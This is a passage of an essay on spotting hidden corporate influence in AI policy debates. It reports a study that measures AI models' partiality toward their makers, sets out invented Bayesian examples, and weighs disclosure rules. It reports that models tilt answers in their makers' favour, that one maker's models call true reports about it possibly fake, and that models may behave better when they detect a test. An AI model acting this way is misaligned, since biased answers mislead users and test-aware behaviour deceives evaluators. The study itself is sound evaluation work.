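Here s is ½ if the story is about the model's own maker and −½ if it is about another company. θ is the model's partiality. It is 0 if the model gives its maker no special treatment, and would be 1 if the model were entirely favorable to its maker and entirely unfavorable to everyone else. To see how large θ could get by chance, they shuffled the unexplained part of the ratings a million times and re-estimated θ each time.

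| Company | Partiality (θ) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are far too large to be due to chance, and the other three are consistent with no bias. Since the rating scale is four points wide, xAI's figure is about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's is about 0.14.

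The design deals well with the obvious objections. A Google model helped choose the stories, but this matters little because every company's models discussed the same ones. The judges showed no detectable bias toward their own makers. Results barely changed when Finke and Casper allowed for events that happened after a model's training data ended.

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which is a harder problem. At least 23 answers from two of Anthropic's Claude models mentioned the possibility of a test. At all four companies whose models showed a measurable bias, the newest model was among the least biased. The bias could be shrinking, or newer models could be behaving better when they detect a test.

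A keyword search flagged possible suspicion that a story was fabricated in 22 percent of the answers Anthropic's Claude models gave about Anthropic, compared with 9 percent of their answers about other companies. A user who brought a true report to one of these models could come away thinking it was fake. However, the Claude models were the only ones that sometimes volunteered that they had a conflict of interest.

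The experiment can't show why the bias exists. A company may have trained it in deliberately, or it may be a by-product of something else, such as training on employees' writing or an instruction like the one in Anthropic's published guidelines, which ask Claude to be cautious about actions that would harm the company's reputation. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could have developed the goal of protecting its maker without anyone intending it. Only deliberate training would fit manufactured doubt, which requires a sponsor that acts knowingly.

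The study was also about company controversies in general, so a model whose answers favor its maker on a billing complaint might still give fair answers about extinction risk. Outsiders could test this without the companies' permission by giving each model the published evidence that its maker's systems had escaped their controls, giving it similar evidence about a competitor, and comparing the answers.

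### How much one sign should change a judgment

The signs differ greatly in how much they reveal, and a small calculation shows why. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain group is running a hidden counter-campaign and a 90 percent chance that it is an ordinary lobby. The odds are then 1 to 9. When the observer sees a sign, the odds change by this rule:

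new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign in a counter-campaign ÷ chance of the sign in ordinary lobbying)

| Sign (invented numbers) | Chance in a counter-campaign | Chance in ordinary lobbying | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group demands more evidence before any regulation | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 12% |
| The group runs fake accounts that pose as its opponents | 20% | 1% | 20 | 69% |

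Nearly every counter-campaign demands evidence, but so do most ordinary lobbies, so the demand is a weak warning sign. Impersonation is a much stronger sign, even though most counter-campaigns never try it. Goldberg and Vandenberg chose the tactics that all known offenders share, a method that can pick weak signs and miss strong ones because it ignores how often innocent groups use each tactic. For AI lobbying, nobody has counted how often innocent groups use these tactics.

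Finding no impersonation would lower the probability only from 10 to about 8 percent. Finding fake accounts raises it to 69 percent only if the observer is sure the group was behind them. If there is a 50 percent chance that it was, the probability is halfway between 69 and 8 percent, or about 39 percent. This uncertainty applies to the "Jonathan Doomer" account, which posed as a worried critic of AI, because its link to Leading the Future's network is an inference.

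Observers can also easily count the same evidence more than once. One contract with a marketing agency can produce hidden payments, matching posts and messages favoring a single party. Multiplying a separate ratio for each sign would treat the three as independent evidence, even though they come from the same contract.

### The same signs among groups that warn

Groups that amplify warnings about AI should face the same tests, some of them reversed. No private document has shown that a donor or advocate was less afraid of AI than they claimed. Some of the funding is hidden, because Public First Action does not have to name all its donors.

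Advocates can also demand impossible proof, for example by insisting that engineers prove a future system will never cause a catastrophe before allowing any development. Anyone who keeps postponing a predicted disaster without explaining why the last forecast failed is protecting a claim from refutation. An advocate who treats every skeptic as a company mouthpiece is making a personal attack. Anthropic pays for much of the advocacy and also makes models whose output favors that advocacy.

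Donors can influence safety research without telling anyone what to find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that certain heart drugs were safe and effective. The scientists were sincere, but the money helped them become prominent in their field. A foundation that supported only researchers who already feared extinction could have the same effect on the study of AI. To measure this effect, researchers would need to know which applicants foundations had turned down.

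*Corporate Loyalty* should face these tests too. A student AI safety group funded it, and Casper and Finke thank Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group OpenAI had subpoenaed, for ideas and feedback. Casper also co-wrote the paper comparing calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics. But he and Finke disclosed the help and the funding, announced their plan in advance and released their code, so a skeptical reader can repeat the work.

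No one has linked groups that warn about AI to fake reporters or to accounts that impersonate their opponents.

### Rules that would make the signs visible

Private companies hold most of the data for these tests. Casper and colleagues propose requiring developers to assess the risks of their most advanced systems, let an independent body assess them too, and report serious incidents promptly. Regulators would receive the full documents, and the public would see a redacted version. Courts could compare a company's records with those of its competitors, so keeping poor records would no longer be the safest legal strategy.

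Companies object that this would be a burden and would lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do some of it, and that the information would lead to stricter rules only if lawmakers concluded from it that such rules were needed. Both replies are reasonable, but a company that knows regulators will read its risk assessments may have its lawyers write them. An outside assessor can catch some of what the lawyers leave out, though employees can catch more.

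Employees therefore need protection from retaliation, and Casper and colleagues would also reward them for reporting violations. But a chief executive who plays down a danger in an interview may not be breaking any AI regulation, so their proposal might not protect an employee who exposed him. The law would also have to cover serious contradictions between a company's internal findings and its public statements, and override agreements like the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI.

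Casper and colleagues found that in February 2025, only China and the European Union, out of seven jurisdictions, had whistleblower protections of this kind, and none fully required independent assessments. New York and California have since passed AI safety laws, so the American part of that count is out of date.

The most useful rule against hidden funding would require labels to name the original source of the money. Naming only the agency or nonprofit that passed it on doesn't tell the audience who paid, and the vendor behind The Wire by Acutus shows how long the chain of intermediaries can be. Advertising archives should also include paid posts by influencers. Compulsory disclosure exposes people who support unpopular causes, but a high threshold would protect small donors while still revealing anyone able to pay for a national campaign.

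Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to ask authors, reviewers and editors about conflicts of interest several times, retract papers whose authors hid one, and share a database of conflicts. They also want companies to get independent ethical approval for experiments on people, as universities must. Combined with a public register of studies, this requirement would show how much company research is never published. Registration alone isn't enough, because a company can look at its own data before deciding which study to register. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Stopping the Disinformation Playbook* (2017) says that scientists under attack also need people to defend them, which disclosure rules don't provide.

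Finke and Casper suggest that companies publish a policy on how their AI models should discuss the company's controversies, and train the models to mention the conflict of interest. An outside auditor could then repeat the test on each new model, using questions from real conversations so that the model is less likely to detect the test. A published policy would also help show whether the company intended any remaining bias.

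### The harm of a false accusation

The word "denial" implies rejecting an established finding, and a researcher who thinks AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is not doing that.

Mistakes are likely because honest skeptics probably far outnumber paid ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 out of 1,000 public skeptics are secretly working for a sponsor. A test that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others would flag 18 paid skeptics and 98 honest ones. About 84 percent of the people flagged would be honest.

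Some of those people would stop speaking, though they might have found real errors in the warnings. Others might accept a platform from whoever still offered one, possibly the sponsors the accusers were worried about. The public would also have less reason to believe the next accusation, even if bank records supported it.

An accuser can avoid most of this by describing conduct instead of motive. If records show that a company secretly paid for an article, it is enough to say so and correct any errors in the article, without calling the author dishonest, since the author may have believed all of it.
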